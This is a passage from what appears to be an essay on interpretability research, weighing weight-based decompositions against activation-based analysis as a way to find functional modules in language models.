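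Their method ties each component to a feature of the activations, of the kind a sparse autoencoder finds, and switches the component on only when that feature is active. It also checks the result at the matrix's output instead of at the end of the model. Removing the components linked to a chosen feature had 6.7 times as large an effect on that feature, relative to other features, as removing random components. But Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unneeded components be removable in any combination, so their components may have the same weakness as the six for "her". The largest model they decomposed as a whole was GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters.

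Neither group has tested whether syntax and meaning have separate components. To test this, one could find the components a model needs for "are" and the ones it needs for "rusty", delete each set from the weights separately, and look for a double dissociation on new sentences.

### Are weights a better anatomy than activations?

Weights are more like brain tissue than activations are. They stay the same across inputs and exist even when the model isn't running, whereas an activation lasts for one token. A researcher can delete a component once and then test the altered model on any input. Weights can also show a division that isn't visible in the units, as when two functions send different signals through the same units.

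Deleting part of the weights can cause the same problem as zero ablation, so Bushnaq and colleagues are only partly right to add that it avoids having to choose a replacement value, such as zero or the mean, for an activation. In their own model, removing one component of the last attention layer almost destroyed the ability to close a bracket, probably because that component sets the usual size of the activations that later parts receive.

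The main argument against weights is that they don't show by themselves what the network does with them. Cao and colleagues stress that a matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and that only the activations show which of these the model uses. Weights can also be too general to belong to any one function. In the 67-million-parameter model, a pair of components that directs attention to recent tokens matters for almost every token. The pair could help move both the information that "keys" is plural and the information that keys are metal, so the two would share weights but stay separate in the activations.

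Activations are also an ambiguous guide to modules. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) grouped the units of simple networks by what they respond to and, separately, by how they affect the output. The two groupings had little in common, so a unit's module depended on which criterion the researchers used. A weight component has a direction it reads and a direction it writes, so it at least describes both what it responds to and what it affects.

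Weights are therefore the better analogue of brain tissue, but researchers need activations to find the boundaries between parts. For large models, the choice between weights and activations is still mostly hypothetical, because nobody has yet divided all of a large model's weights into parts that pass the strictest test.
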